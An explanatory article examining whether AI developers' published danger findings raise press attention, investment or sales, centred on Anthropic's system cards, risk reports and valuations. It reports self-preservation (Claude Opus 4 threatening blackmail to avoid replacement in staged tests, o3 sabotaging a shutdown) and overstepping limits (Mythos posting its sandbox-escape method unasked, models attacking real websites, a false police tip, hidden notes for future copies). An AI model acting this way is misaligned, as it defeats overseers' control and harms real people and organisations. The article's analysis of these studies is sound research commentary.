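# How investors, customers and the press respond when AI developers disclose dangers in their models

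## The claim that danger findings raise demand, and the disclosures it rests on

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behavior, and several publish what they find. They may report that a new model can break into computer systems, could help someone make a biological weapon, or tried to blackmail a person in a staged test. A danger disclosure is any public statement of this kind by the developer. Critics have long suspected that these disclosures also serve as advertising, reasoning that a product frightening enough to need a warning must be powerful. The developers deny it. Other critics think the warnings scare the public away and that the companies would do better to talk about benefits.

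Most of the dispute concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI in 2021, partly over differences about safety. Anthropic has since disclosed more about the dangers of its models than its rivals have about theirs. It listed its shares in November 2026, so outsiders can now watch investors react to its news day by day.

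### What developers publish, and why

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was 120 pages long, according to a commentary in Fortune (2025). Some of its contents would ordinarily be considered bad advertising. According to a news story in Fortune (2025), Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had advised against deploying an early version. Apollo had seen more strategic deception in that version than in any other leading model it had studied. Early versions also complied with requests for help planning terrorist attacks, a problem Anthropic said it had largely fixed.

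A risk report is a periodic assessment of the dangers of all a developer's models. Anthropic piloted the format in October 2025 with a report on misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it independently. The first regular report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February, and the company expected to issue a new one every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the risk report covers models that Anthropic runs only internally, weighs the safeguards along with the models' abilities, and gives an overall rating for each category of danger. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models as very low but not negligible, and gave the same rating to the risk that they help people produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It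 rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty.

A company may publish bad news about its own product because it has promised to or because the law requires it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, obliges the company to issue risk reports, with some passages redacted, and to seek outside review of them. In a statement on American leadership in AI, Amodei described SB 53, a California act that Anthropic supported and that requires the largest developers to make their safety protocols public. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) also argued that developers should publish a system card with every covered model or major new capability and a risk report at least every six months, so that governments, evaluators and the public have a record of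 what the models can do.

If a rule already requires a developer to publish a card, publishing it is weak evidence of a publicity plan for that particular model. But Anthropic wrote its own policy, and it still decides the card's content, wording and emphasis, and much of its timing. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, judged the risk reports valuable for transparency but pointed out that they rely largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was impressed by how much alarming material Anthropic had published in the August 2026 edition without having to, provided that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

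The idea that disclosure helps sales comes from Anthropic's own leadership as well as from hostile critics. In WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, Amodei compared the company's reports on its models' limits to a carmaker's crash-test films. Footage of a dummy flying through a windscreen is shocking, but a buyer who learns that the maker then improved the car may be more willing to buy it. Her version, however, depends on the maker having fixed the fault.

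### Three versions of the claim

The demand claim is that danger disclosures raise attention, investment or sales for the company that makes them. One of these effects can occur without another, though people often treat them as one. A scandal brings attention but may drive customers away, and investors may pay more for a company whose sales have not changed.

One version of the claim is that a frightening finding wins coverage that an ordinary product launch would not. Its best-known advocate is David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser. He described a pattern in which Anthropic releases a new model alongside a study showing the worst possible implication of the technology, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic’s “Too Dangerous to Release” Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing*. His main example is the blackmail research. After the Opus 4 card, Anthropic ran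 a wider study of similar scenarios. Sacks told an interviewer in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the study's designers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline. He argued that the set-up left blackmail as the only logical result, and that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour outside a laboratory.

Sacks has a fair point that a contrived scenario can establish little about ordinary use, but that does not show that Anthropic staged the result to sell its own product. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who work in and around Anthropic's research programme, reported the behaviour in models from across the industry, including Claude, and later added simulated cases of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A study that finds the same fault in every company's model gives buyers little reason to prefer one of them. Sacks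 also alleges an intention, whereas the attention version of the claim is about an effect, and a finding designed for headlines may not attract attention.

Some critics argue that warnings about AI also serve as pitches to investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes this argument most fully, using "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay on catastrophic dangers from AI, as its example. Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after the essay appeared, and the magazine's writer called the essay a "pitch deck". The article argues that each alarming line has a second meaning for investors: a technology of unmatched consequence is an enormous market, a company that presents itself as the responsible one has an advantage over competitors, and talk of China catching up makes the next funding round feel patriotic. In *AI might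 “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the industry's spending makes sense only if the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a threat of extinction.

The seventeen days are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that often issues warnings and often raises money will nearly always have issued a warning shortly before raising money. Also, Amodei's essay warned about AI in general, while a danger disclosure is a statement about what a particular developer's model can do or has done. An investor could be moved by one and ignore the other.

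**Sales.** Perry Metzger, chairman of the Washington policy group Alliance for the Future, applied the claim to customers in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Metzger, quoted by Entrepreneur Loop, said the warning had spread excitement about the product and made access to it look like a privilege worth paying for. A gentler form of the claim relies on trust. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn 2025) lists the company's emphasis on safety among the things helping it win over big businesses. In Metzger's account the buyer wants the dangerous ability, whereas in the trust account the buyer sees the danger as a drawback, offset by the supplier's willingness to admit faults and repair them.

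Sacks also makes a different accusation that people often group with the claim about demand. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear to obtain rules that burden its competitors (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). If he were right, the company would gain through legislation, even if no journalist, investor or customer reacted to the warning. Evidence about demand therefore cannot settle that accusation.

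### The case against

The strongest objection to this claim is that danger findings invite regulation, which can take products off the market. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Shortly afterwards the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to comply. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) presents the shutdown as the end of a six-month sequence in which the company's warnings were used against it.

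The order did not cite the warnings, though. Anthropic understood that it was prompted by a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The company's statement, reproduced in Ben Thompson's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* on Stratechery, described the flaws the technique had exposed as minor, already known, and discoverable with other public models. If that is accurate, officials treated Anthropic's models more severely than comparable ones, and a likely reason is that the company had spent months describing its models as dangerous. This is an inference, and the government disputed Anthropic's account of events.

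Scrutiny from Congress has also followed disclosure. After Anthropic reported security incidents in the summer of 2026, Rep. Casar's office sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered. Casar asked whether the three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones, and how close a model had come to obtaining funds when it tried.

Anthropic has given investors a similar assessment in writing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that inadequate safety measures could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm. *Anthropic's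 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also named "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies must disclose material risks when they sell shares, and lawyers tend to list everything, so the length reflects caution about liability more than a forecast. Still, a company that privately regarded its dangers as a selling point would be telling shareholders the opposite.

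The regulation reply and the regulatory capture accusation both assume that warnings lead to rules, but they differ on whom the rules hurt. Amodei answers the accusation by pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The June order certainly hurt Anthropic, but a licensing system that only rich companies could afford might help it. Whether a new warning makes the company look more or less valuable to an investor will depend on which of these the investor expects, and that may change from one year to the next.

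Others think warnings simply repel people. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei had fuelled public hostility to AI and made business harder for the industry (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Baker was speaking on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and in the same discussion Sacks accused Amodei of profiting from fear. Amodei answered that the public's distrust came mainly from the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it had promised. He had no more data to support his explanation than Baker did.

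A parallel from airline history supports Baker. By the 1930s, airlines had learned to keep mountains, night flying and maintenance out of their advertisements because each reminded passengers of a crash. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) uses this history to argue that Anthropic's warnings reassure engineers, business buyers and investors but alarm everybody else. If Gioino is right, one disclosure could raise demand among businesses and lower it among individual users. The parallel is imperfect, however, because a security firm may want a model that can hack, while passengers gain nothing from a plane's capacity to crash.

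Much of the public dispute is about whether the warnings are sincere, which matters less than either side supposes. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that people building AI truly believe it could kill everyone and that this is no marketing stunt. Serazio quotes Coxon but argues that an honest warning can still sell. Thompson goes further in Stratechery, arguing that Anthropic's safety reasons serve its business so well because the company believes them. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Entrepreneur Loop, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution over Mythos to be warranted. Even Sacks placed the Mythos hacking findings "more on the legitimate side". In June 2026, an expert at Trinity College Dublin called another Anthropic warning a clever marketing trick (Brennan, 2026,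 *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*). These are opinions about motive and accuracy, and they don't show whether anyone bought more.

### The main disclosures and what the claim predicts for them

Danger disclosures fall into three kinds that ought to affect demand differently. A capability finding is that a model can do something dangerous. A misbehaviour finding is that it did, or tended to do, something its developer did not want. A safety measure is a step the developer takes in response to danger, such as holding a model back. One Mythos test produced both kinds of finding. Testers asked the model to break out of a sealed computing environment and send a message if it succeeded, and it did, which is a capability finding. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked, which is a misbehaviour finding.

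| Date | Developer | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | OpenAI | Staged release of GPT-2, a text generator, over fears of mass-produced misinformation | Capability finding and safety measure |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 attempts blackmail in a test to avoid being shut down | Misbehaviour finding |
| 27 March 2026 | Anthropic | Leak about the unreleased Claude Mythos | Capability finding |
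| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Launch of Claude Mythos Preview, with access limited to selected organisations | Capability finding and safety measure, with some misbehaviour findings |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety measure following misbehaviour findings |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Report that Claude took unintended actions on real websites | Misbehaviour finding |
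| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Delay in training its next model | Safety measure |

The GPT-2 episode set the pattern for the argument. Some researchers accused OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked, of exaggerating the danger to get media attention. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, when the feared harms had not appeared. The March 2026 leak is not strictly a danger disclosure, because Anthropic did not choose to publish it. The table includes it because outsiders learned of the danger before the launch, and the dates of the leak and the launch allow some comparison. Reuters reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

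The demand claim is most plausible for capability findings. A model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws is useful to anyone who defends software, so the attention, investment and sales versions of the claim all predict a rise. But most customers could not buy Mythos in April 2026, so the sales version would have to predict a queue for access, or higher sales of Anthropic's other models by association.

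The claim is harder to support for misbehaviour findings. Blackmail makes a good story, so the attention version still predicts coverage, but a tendency to blackmail people doesn't make a model better at work such as processing invoices. Investment or sales would rise only if investors or customers took the misconduct as a sign of intelligence, or the developer's admission as a sign of honesty. Baker and Gioino predict a fall. If demand rose after capability findings and fell after misbehaviour findings, the most likely explanation would be that ability raises demand and danger merely accompanies it.

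A safety measure hurts the company's business at once, because a shelved model earns nothing and a delay in training gives competitors time. If the claim is right, a reputation for responsibility or the allure of scarcity outweighs that loss. The November delay is the clearest of the seven examples, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The claim becomes untestable, however, if a release, a refusal to release and a government shutdown all count as advertising. To avoid this, its advocates would need to say beforehand which reaction they expect.

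### Why a test is difficult

Disclosures arrive as bundled news, meaning several pieces of news released together, so that nobody can assign the reaction to one of them. A system card comes out with a model by definition, and the model is usually better than the one before. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk that Mythos Preview might act against its makers' intentions, bears the date of the model's launch. The problem can be put as a sum. Let *R* be the observed change in coverage, valuation or sales. Then

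*R* = *M* + *D* + *O*

where *M* is the effect of having a better model, *D* the effect of the danger disclosure and *O* the effect of everything else that happened in the period. The demand claim is that *D* is greater than zero, and only *R* is visible. To isolate *D*, someone would have to release the same model to the same public at the same moment without the warning, which no developer can do.

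Comparing the launch with a rival's silent release helps only a little. Subtracting one from the other leaves *D* plus the difference between the two models and the difference between the two sets of other news, and either difference could easily be larger than *D*. The sum is also too simple, because a capability finding changes what people believe about the model. A customer may respond to the fact that Mythos finds software flaws and not care that Anthropic presented it as a warning. Separating the effect of the ability from the effect of the warning would require presenting the same ability to some people as a boast and to others as a danger.

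OpenAI's August 2026 announcement was especially mixed, combining a misbehaviour finding, a capability finding and a safety measure with a hint of a stronger product to come. Kahn reports that OpenAI described new safety controls and a two-week pause in parts of its training, after its models had escaped a research environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also disclosed that an unreleased model called Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own framework. Risk reports should be easier to separate from product news because they don't accompany a launch, but Anthropic's August 2026 report also revealed an unreleased internal model.

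Critics also err in their choice of cases, returning to the same few famous examples, chiefly GPT-2, the blackmail test and Mythos. Most system cards draw no visible reaction, so people seldom cite them. Suppose that a developer publishes twenty cards, each containing something alarming, and three become news. Studying only those three would suggest that alarm always brings attention, when it did so in 15 percent of cases. A researcher who counted all twenty might also ask what else the three had in common, such as an unusually strong model.

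Press coverage also selects among the findings within a single report. Most coverage of the August risk report led with Anthropic's decision to raise its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* identified a different finding as the most serious, an eleven-month lapse in which filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Readers who relied on the headlines would have missed this finding, which fits the advertising theory worst because it reflected on the company's own care and did not make its models look powerful.

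The count should also include releases without a model card. Fortune reported that in the months before Opus 4, critics faulted Google and OpenAI for publishing model cards late or not at all. If those companies had seen a frank card as free publicity, they would have had good reason to publish on time, though they may have had other priorities or enough attention already. Commentary in Fortune on the blackmail test raised the more worrying possibility that the backlash against Anthropic would lead other developers to disclose less.

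## Press coverage of danger findings

A finding deep inside a long report gets publicity only after a journalist picks it out and an editor fits it into a headline. The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 is the easiest case to trace, because Anthropic published the original account, a launch announcement and later a full study, all of which can be compared with the news stories.

### What Anthropic reported

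The system card describes the test in three paragraphs on page 28, in a chapter on whether the model had hidden or harmful aims. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The testers instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails presented the new system as more capable and holding the same values, and more often when they implied its values differed.

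Anthropic also explained that testers had obtained this behaviour by limiting the model's options to blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ways of avoiding replacement, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. In its summary of the chapter, the company described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models, and did not consider them a major new risk.

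"Rare" and "84 percent" sound contradictory, but they measure different things. If the model never blackmails anyone outside situations like the one in the test, then

*P*(blackmail) = *P*(such a situation arises) × *P*(blackmail in such a situation)

The 84 percent is an estimate of how often the model attempts blackmail when it faces a threat to itself, a damaging secret and no honest way out. The word "rare" describes how often blackmail happens across all sessions, and Anthropic gave no number for how often that situation arises. If it arose in one session in 100,000, the model would attempt blackmail in fewer than one session in 100,000. Anyone who repeats the 84 percent without describing the situation presents a conditional rate as a general one.

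Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), did not mention the blackmail finding. It called Opus 4 the world's best coding model, included praise from software firms, and showed notes the model had kept while playing Pokémon. The only misbehaviour it discussed was taking shortcuts to finish a task, which Anthropic had reduced. One sentence near the end mentioned extensive testing and stricter safeguards. A company that planned to sell this model through fear would probably have put the blackmail finding where customers look. But Anthropic published the system card at the same time and may have expected reporters to read it, so the omission is evidence about the company's plan but little evidence about the disclosure's effect.

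Anthropic's "most concerning findings" were in many cases about how readily early versions of the model obeyed harmful instructions, not about blackmail. That problem made fewer headlines than blackmail did, perhaps because training had largely fixed it before release and because the blackmail test had a storyline.

### What reporters kept

Some early coverage left out the danger findings. MacRumors' *Claude 4 Debuts with Two New Models Focused on Coding and Reasoning* (2025) appeared on launch day and followed the company's emphasis. Axios published *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) a day later. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, mentioned only one of the test's conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) made clear in its headline that nobody had been harmed. The headline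 of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* added "in '84% of rollouts'" without describing the scenario. A rollout is a single run of a test, but a reader who did not know the term could easily have taken the figure for the rate at which Claude blackmails its users.

The articles were more careful than their headlines. Fortune (2025) itself called the test "fictional and highly contrived". The Fortune, Axios and BBC stories treated the main details as follows.

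| Detail in the system card | Axios | BBC | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional emails or company | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Instruction to consider long-term consequences | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| No option except blackmail or replacement | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Blackmail in 84 percent of runs | "On multiple occasions" | "Often" | In most scenarios |
| Extreme actions rare and hard to elicit | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |

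None of the three printed the 84 percent figure, which PC Gamer's headline gave without the scenario behind it. Most of the lost context was therefore in the articles but missing from their headlines. Axios is a partial exception because it also shortened a quotation. Apollo Research had reported that the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Axios stopped quoting just before Apollo's remark that these attempts would probably not have worked. It did tell readers that Apollo had tested an early version, and it questioned Anthropic's executives at their developer conference. Jan Leike, who led the company's safety work, answered that "we ended up in a really good spot".

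### Did the designers engineer the result?

David Sacks's complaint about the 200 reworked prompts, described in the previous section, was mostly accurate, and the researchers had disclosed the reworking themselves. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Aengus Lynch, who worked on the wider study, on "iterating hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude. Anthropic wrote in its full account of the study that it had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and it listed some of the techniques. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the rest of the board in time. Anthropic also reported that it knew of no such behaviour in real use, a point Sacks later used against it.

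His inferences from these facts are weaker. He told Fox Business that blackmail was the only logical result, but a model could always accept being replaced, and not every model resorted to blackmail. Anthropic gave the same prompt to 16 models, 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent, but OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 15 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did.

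Sacks also said that the model was following instructions, but this is wrong for a similar reason. The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone. When they explicitly told Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 percent to 37 percent. It would have fallen to zero if the model had been following instructions.

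Opus 4 may have blackmailed the executive because it recognised the scenario as fiction and played along. To test this, the researchers asked the model to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real situation. In 500 runs, it stated that the situation was real 107 times and resorted to blackmail in 59 of those runs (55.1 percent). It stated that it was in a test 324 times and resorted to blackmail in 21 of those (6.5 percent). If the model were only acting, it should have blackmailed more often when it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic warned that a model's stated reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour, so this result weakens the play-acting explanation but does not rule it out.

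Sacks's objection does hold for frequency. Researchers who search for the worst case and find it have shown that the behaviour is possible, but they have not estimated how often it will happen. Coverage of the wider study included this point, with Fortune (2025) quoting the researchers' statement that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm".

The story changed as people retold it. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, described the study from memory on the same television programme that interviewed Sacks. According to Fox Business, she said that every model had exceeded its permissions and burrowed into systems it had no authority to enter. In the experiment, however, the researchers had given the models full access to the company's email. Sacks was arguing partly against a version more alarming than anything Anthropic had written.

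Google's model had blackmailed at the same rate as Claude, but the behaviour became associated with Claude. In May 2026, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returned to the behaviour and to ways of training it out. Anthropic now blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and reported that newer models no longer behaved this way. Gulf News ran the headline *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A company that discloses a fault can evidently get bad headlines again when it reports the repair.

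### Mythos and the police tip

The Mythos coverage also distorted the finding in its choice of emphasis. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, led with the model's abilities and its "striking leap" in benchmark scores, but many reporters led with its escape from a sealed computer. Examples include Landymore's *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, published by Futurism, and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Neither headline mentions that the testers had told the model to try to escape, though Tech Newsday explained this in its second paragraph. The model's unrequested posts about its method, which are better evidence of its conduct, appeared lower down. The sealed computer was also separate from the system holding the model's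 weights, the numbers that make up the model, so Mythos had not freed itself from Anthropic.

In July 2026, AI models did escape a test environment, but by accident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* added that Anthropic had told Claude it was working in a simulation with no internet access, and the model acted accordingly. The incidents included one model attacking a real company's website in four separate runs. The headlines were accurate, but a reader who knew only that the models had broken into real systems would have the wrong idea of why.

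In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites. The best known is a false tip about unsolved murders that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, submitted to a Philadelphia police site in July. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, and the tip ended up in spam, but Fortune's coverage included the police department's view that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip was "unacceptable". The blackmail test involved a fictional engineer, whereas this incident involved a real police department that criticized Anthropic's supervision. The disclosure is also hard to see as advertising, since it described a false tip from a small model.

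### How much coverage there is

News about AI risk has grown. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 for those containing at least one of 33 terms for AI and at least one of 139 words for risk or uncertainty. The share of such articles rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, and the rise was especially steep after 2022.

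The count is a loose one. An article about a chip company that mentions AI once and an uncertain market once would qualify. Shen sorted the articles statistically into 18 topics and read the 20 most typical articles in each, and in four topics no more than three of the 20 discussed harm from AI in any substance. Shen then matched the other 14 topics to a standard classification of AI risks with seven categories. The category for unsafe or failing AI systems, where a blackmailing model would belong, received no weight at all. The Journal did cover such stories, but they were too few, or too mixed with other subjects, to form a topic of their own. The increase mostly reflects news about privacy, misinformation, misuse and economic harm. (Shen built the count to study share returns, and found a reliable link only for the misinformation category.)

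So the twenty-five-fold rise is very weak evidence about the effect of system cards. AI also became a much bigger subject in those years, and the number of articles that mention both AI and risk would have grown even if developers had disclosed nothing. Counting the stories about every release, alarming or not, would be a better test of the attention claim, but the count would have to allow for stories about dangers replacing other stories about the same release. Claude 4 was going to get some coverage anyway, as the MacRumors story shows, and an editor with room for one article about it may have run one on blackmail instead of one on coding. The disclosure would then have changed what people read about Anthropic without increasing the number of articles.

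OpenAI and Google provide a rough comparison. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) identifies the missing and late cards that critics had complained about. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and a governance expert called it "meager". In the week of the Opus 4 launch, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that explained how it tests for dangerous abilities and other risks but described no incident that a reporter could retell. Within days, reporters had such an incident from Palisade Research, an outside group, which reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism after testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. If these few cases are any guide, a disclosure attracts coverage when it includes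 an incident that reporters can retell, and it matters less whether the developer or somebody else supplies it.

### When the suspicion became the story

By the time Anthropic announced Mythos, journalists were reporting the suspicion that such disclosures were marketing along with the findings themselves. Landymore opened the Futurism article by observing that readers might see the announcement as responsible development or as a well-executed "hype maneuver". The newsletter writer Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, wrote that responses to Anthropic's announcements nearly always fall into two camps, one terrified and the other convinced that the announcements are a sales campaign. Ingram compared the company to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in the wolf business. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called this sales technique "business negging", after the insults that some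 men use to attract women.

The sceptics quoted in Ingram's essay include Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, who recalled the alarm in 1995 over SATAN, a program for finding weaknesses in computer networks. Critics at the time compared its release to handing a gun to a child, but the disaster they feared did not happen. SATAN is a fair reminder that predictions of disaster can be wrong, but it looked only for weaknesses that people already knew how to find. Ingram replied that Mythos could find flaws far faster than people, and noted that the US Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had called bankers to an emergency meeting about it. He concluded that Anthropic could be right about Mythos even if it oversells its models.

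A journalist who accuses a company of hype has to repeat the company's claim, which adds to the attention the journalist is criticizing. A count of articles will include the criticism as if it were support.

Some people who accept the warnings worry that a company uses up some of its limited public goodwill each time it announces a danger that also flatters its product, and more when the evidence is thin or the danger fails to appear. If that happens often enough, they argue, the public will ignore a warning that matters. They suggest leaving the announcement to independent evaluators or a government institute, which would have no product to sell. Others reply that people who want to disbelieve such a finding will do so whoever publishes it, and that if companies had stayed silent, the public would have had to rely on leaks. Neither side has measured goodwill, so the argument rests on a plausible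 guess about how audiences tire of warnings.

### The airline comparison

Gioino contrasts Anthropic's warnings with the history of airlines, which after the 1930s moved talk of safety out of their advertisements and into the compulsory briefing before take-off, since turned into short films and songs. Pan Am did advertise its security in the 1980s, in response to a wave of hijacking and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, says the disaster persuaded the whole industry to drop the word "safe".

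Anthropic gave the dangers of AI more prominence in its television advertising than in its launch announcement for Claude 4. One commercial, "There's hope in hard questions", opened on a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones while a narrator asked whether AI could be trusted. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, said he first took it for satire. The Claude 4 announcement read like ordinary marketing, and the danger findings appeared in the system card, a separate technical document. Journalists read the system card and reported the findings.

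Pan Am's case also supports a narrower lesson than the one Gioino draws. The airline had promised safety, and events contradicted the promise. That is a warning to companies that advertise themselves as the safe choice, as Anthropic does, but a system card that admits faults makes no such promise.

### Attention and demand

A well-designed count of articles, searches and social media posts could confirm that danger findings raise attention, but not that anyone wanted the product. The count would include hostile posts. Goldman describes a backlash on social media against the Opus 4 card, especially its report that the model might alert the authorities to a user's wrongdoing. Some people there said the findings made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. The attention may also come from the wrong audience. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, told his readers that the people who need these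 reports are the small minority who track the technology closely.

Coverage can affect share prices without bringing the AI developer any customers, as when shares in cybersecurity firms fell after the Mythos leak. A simple tally of coverage would give equal weight to the PC Gamer and MacRumors stories about Claude 4, although only the MacRumors headline described something a reader might want to use.

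## Private funding rounds after alarming disclosures

Investors in a private AI company get confidential accounts and sales forecasts, and they can question its managers for weeks before committing money. Critics have nevertheless treated the rise in Anthropic's valuation, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, as evidence that disclosing dangers makes a company more valuable. Anthropic repeatedly published alarming findings during that period.

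### How investors price a private company

Investors trade a listed company's shares every day, and the price can move within minutes of important news. A private company usually gets a new official price only when it sells new shares. One or more lead investors study the accounts, negotiate a price and sign a term sheet, a short summary of the main terms. Other investors then join, usually at the same price, and the company announces the result when the round closes. The valuation is that price multiplied by all the company's shares, including the majority that weren't sold in the round. A pre-money valuation leaves out the new investment and a post-money valuation includes it, so a company that raises $10 billion at $350 billion pre-money has a post-money valuation of $360 billion.

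Anthropic announced its funding round on 28 May 2026, about six weeks after the first reported offers. By 15 April investors were offering to invest at a valuation of about $800 billion, and Anthropic resisted these offers, as Mascarenhas, Torrence and colleagues reported in *Anthropic attracts investor offers at US$800 bil valuation*. Investors also received figures that were not public until the press obtained them. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now*, these showed first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion and a second-quarter forecast of $10.9 billion. By 15 May four firms had agreed to lead the round at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Quartz (2026).

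Outsiders therefore see only one price, often weeks after the negotiators settled it. A warning published between the agreement and the announcement cannot have raised that price. A warning published earlier was one of many things the investors knew, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight they gave it.

### Anthropic's valuations and its warnings

The Next Web's *Anthropic is considering a funding round* gives the valuations for 2025, and Anthropic announced the two rounds of 2026 itself.

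| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Valuation of $61.5 billion | Valuation |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 system card, with the blackmail test | Misbehaviour finding |
| September 2025 | Valuation of $183 billion | Valuation |
| 7 January 2026 | Press report of a round at $350 billion pre-money | Valuation |
| 26 January 2026 | Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" | General warning |
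| 12 February 2026 | $30 billion raised at $380 billion post-money | Valuation |
| 27 March 2026 | Leak about Claude Mythos | Capability finding |
| 7 April 2026 | Launch of Claude Mythos Preview | Capability finding and safety measure |
| 28 May 2026 | $65 billion raised at $965 billion post-money | Valuation |

Anthropic's valuation tripled between March and September 2025, so the blackmail finding did not frighten investors away. There is no sign that it attracted them either, because the valuation also doubled over the next five months, when the company published nothing as notorious. The valuation rose fastest between February and May 2026, by roughly 30 percent a month compared with 15 to 20 percent before. This fits the demand claim, since the period includes Mythos, but revenue also grew fastest then.

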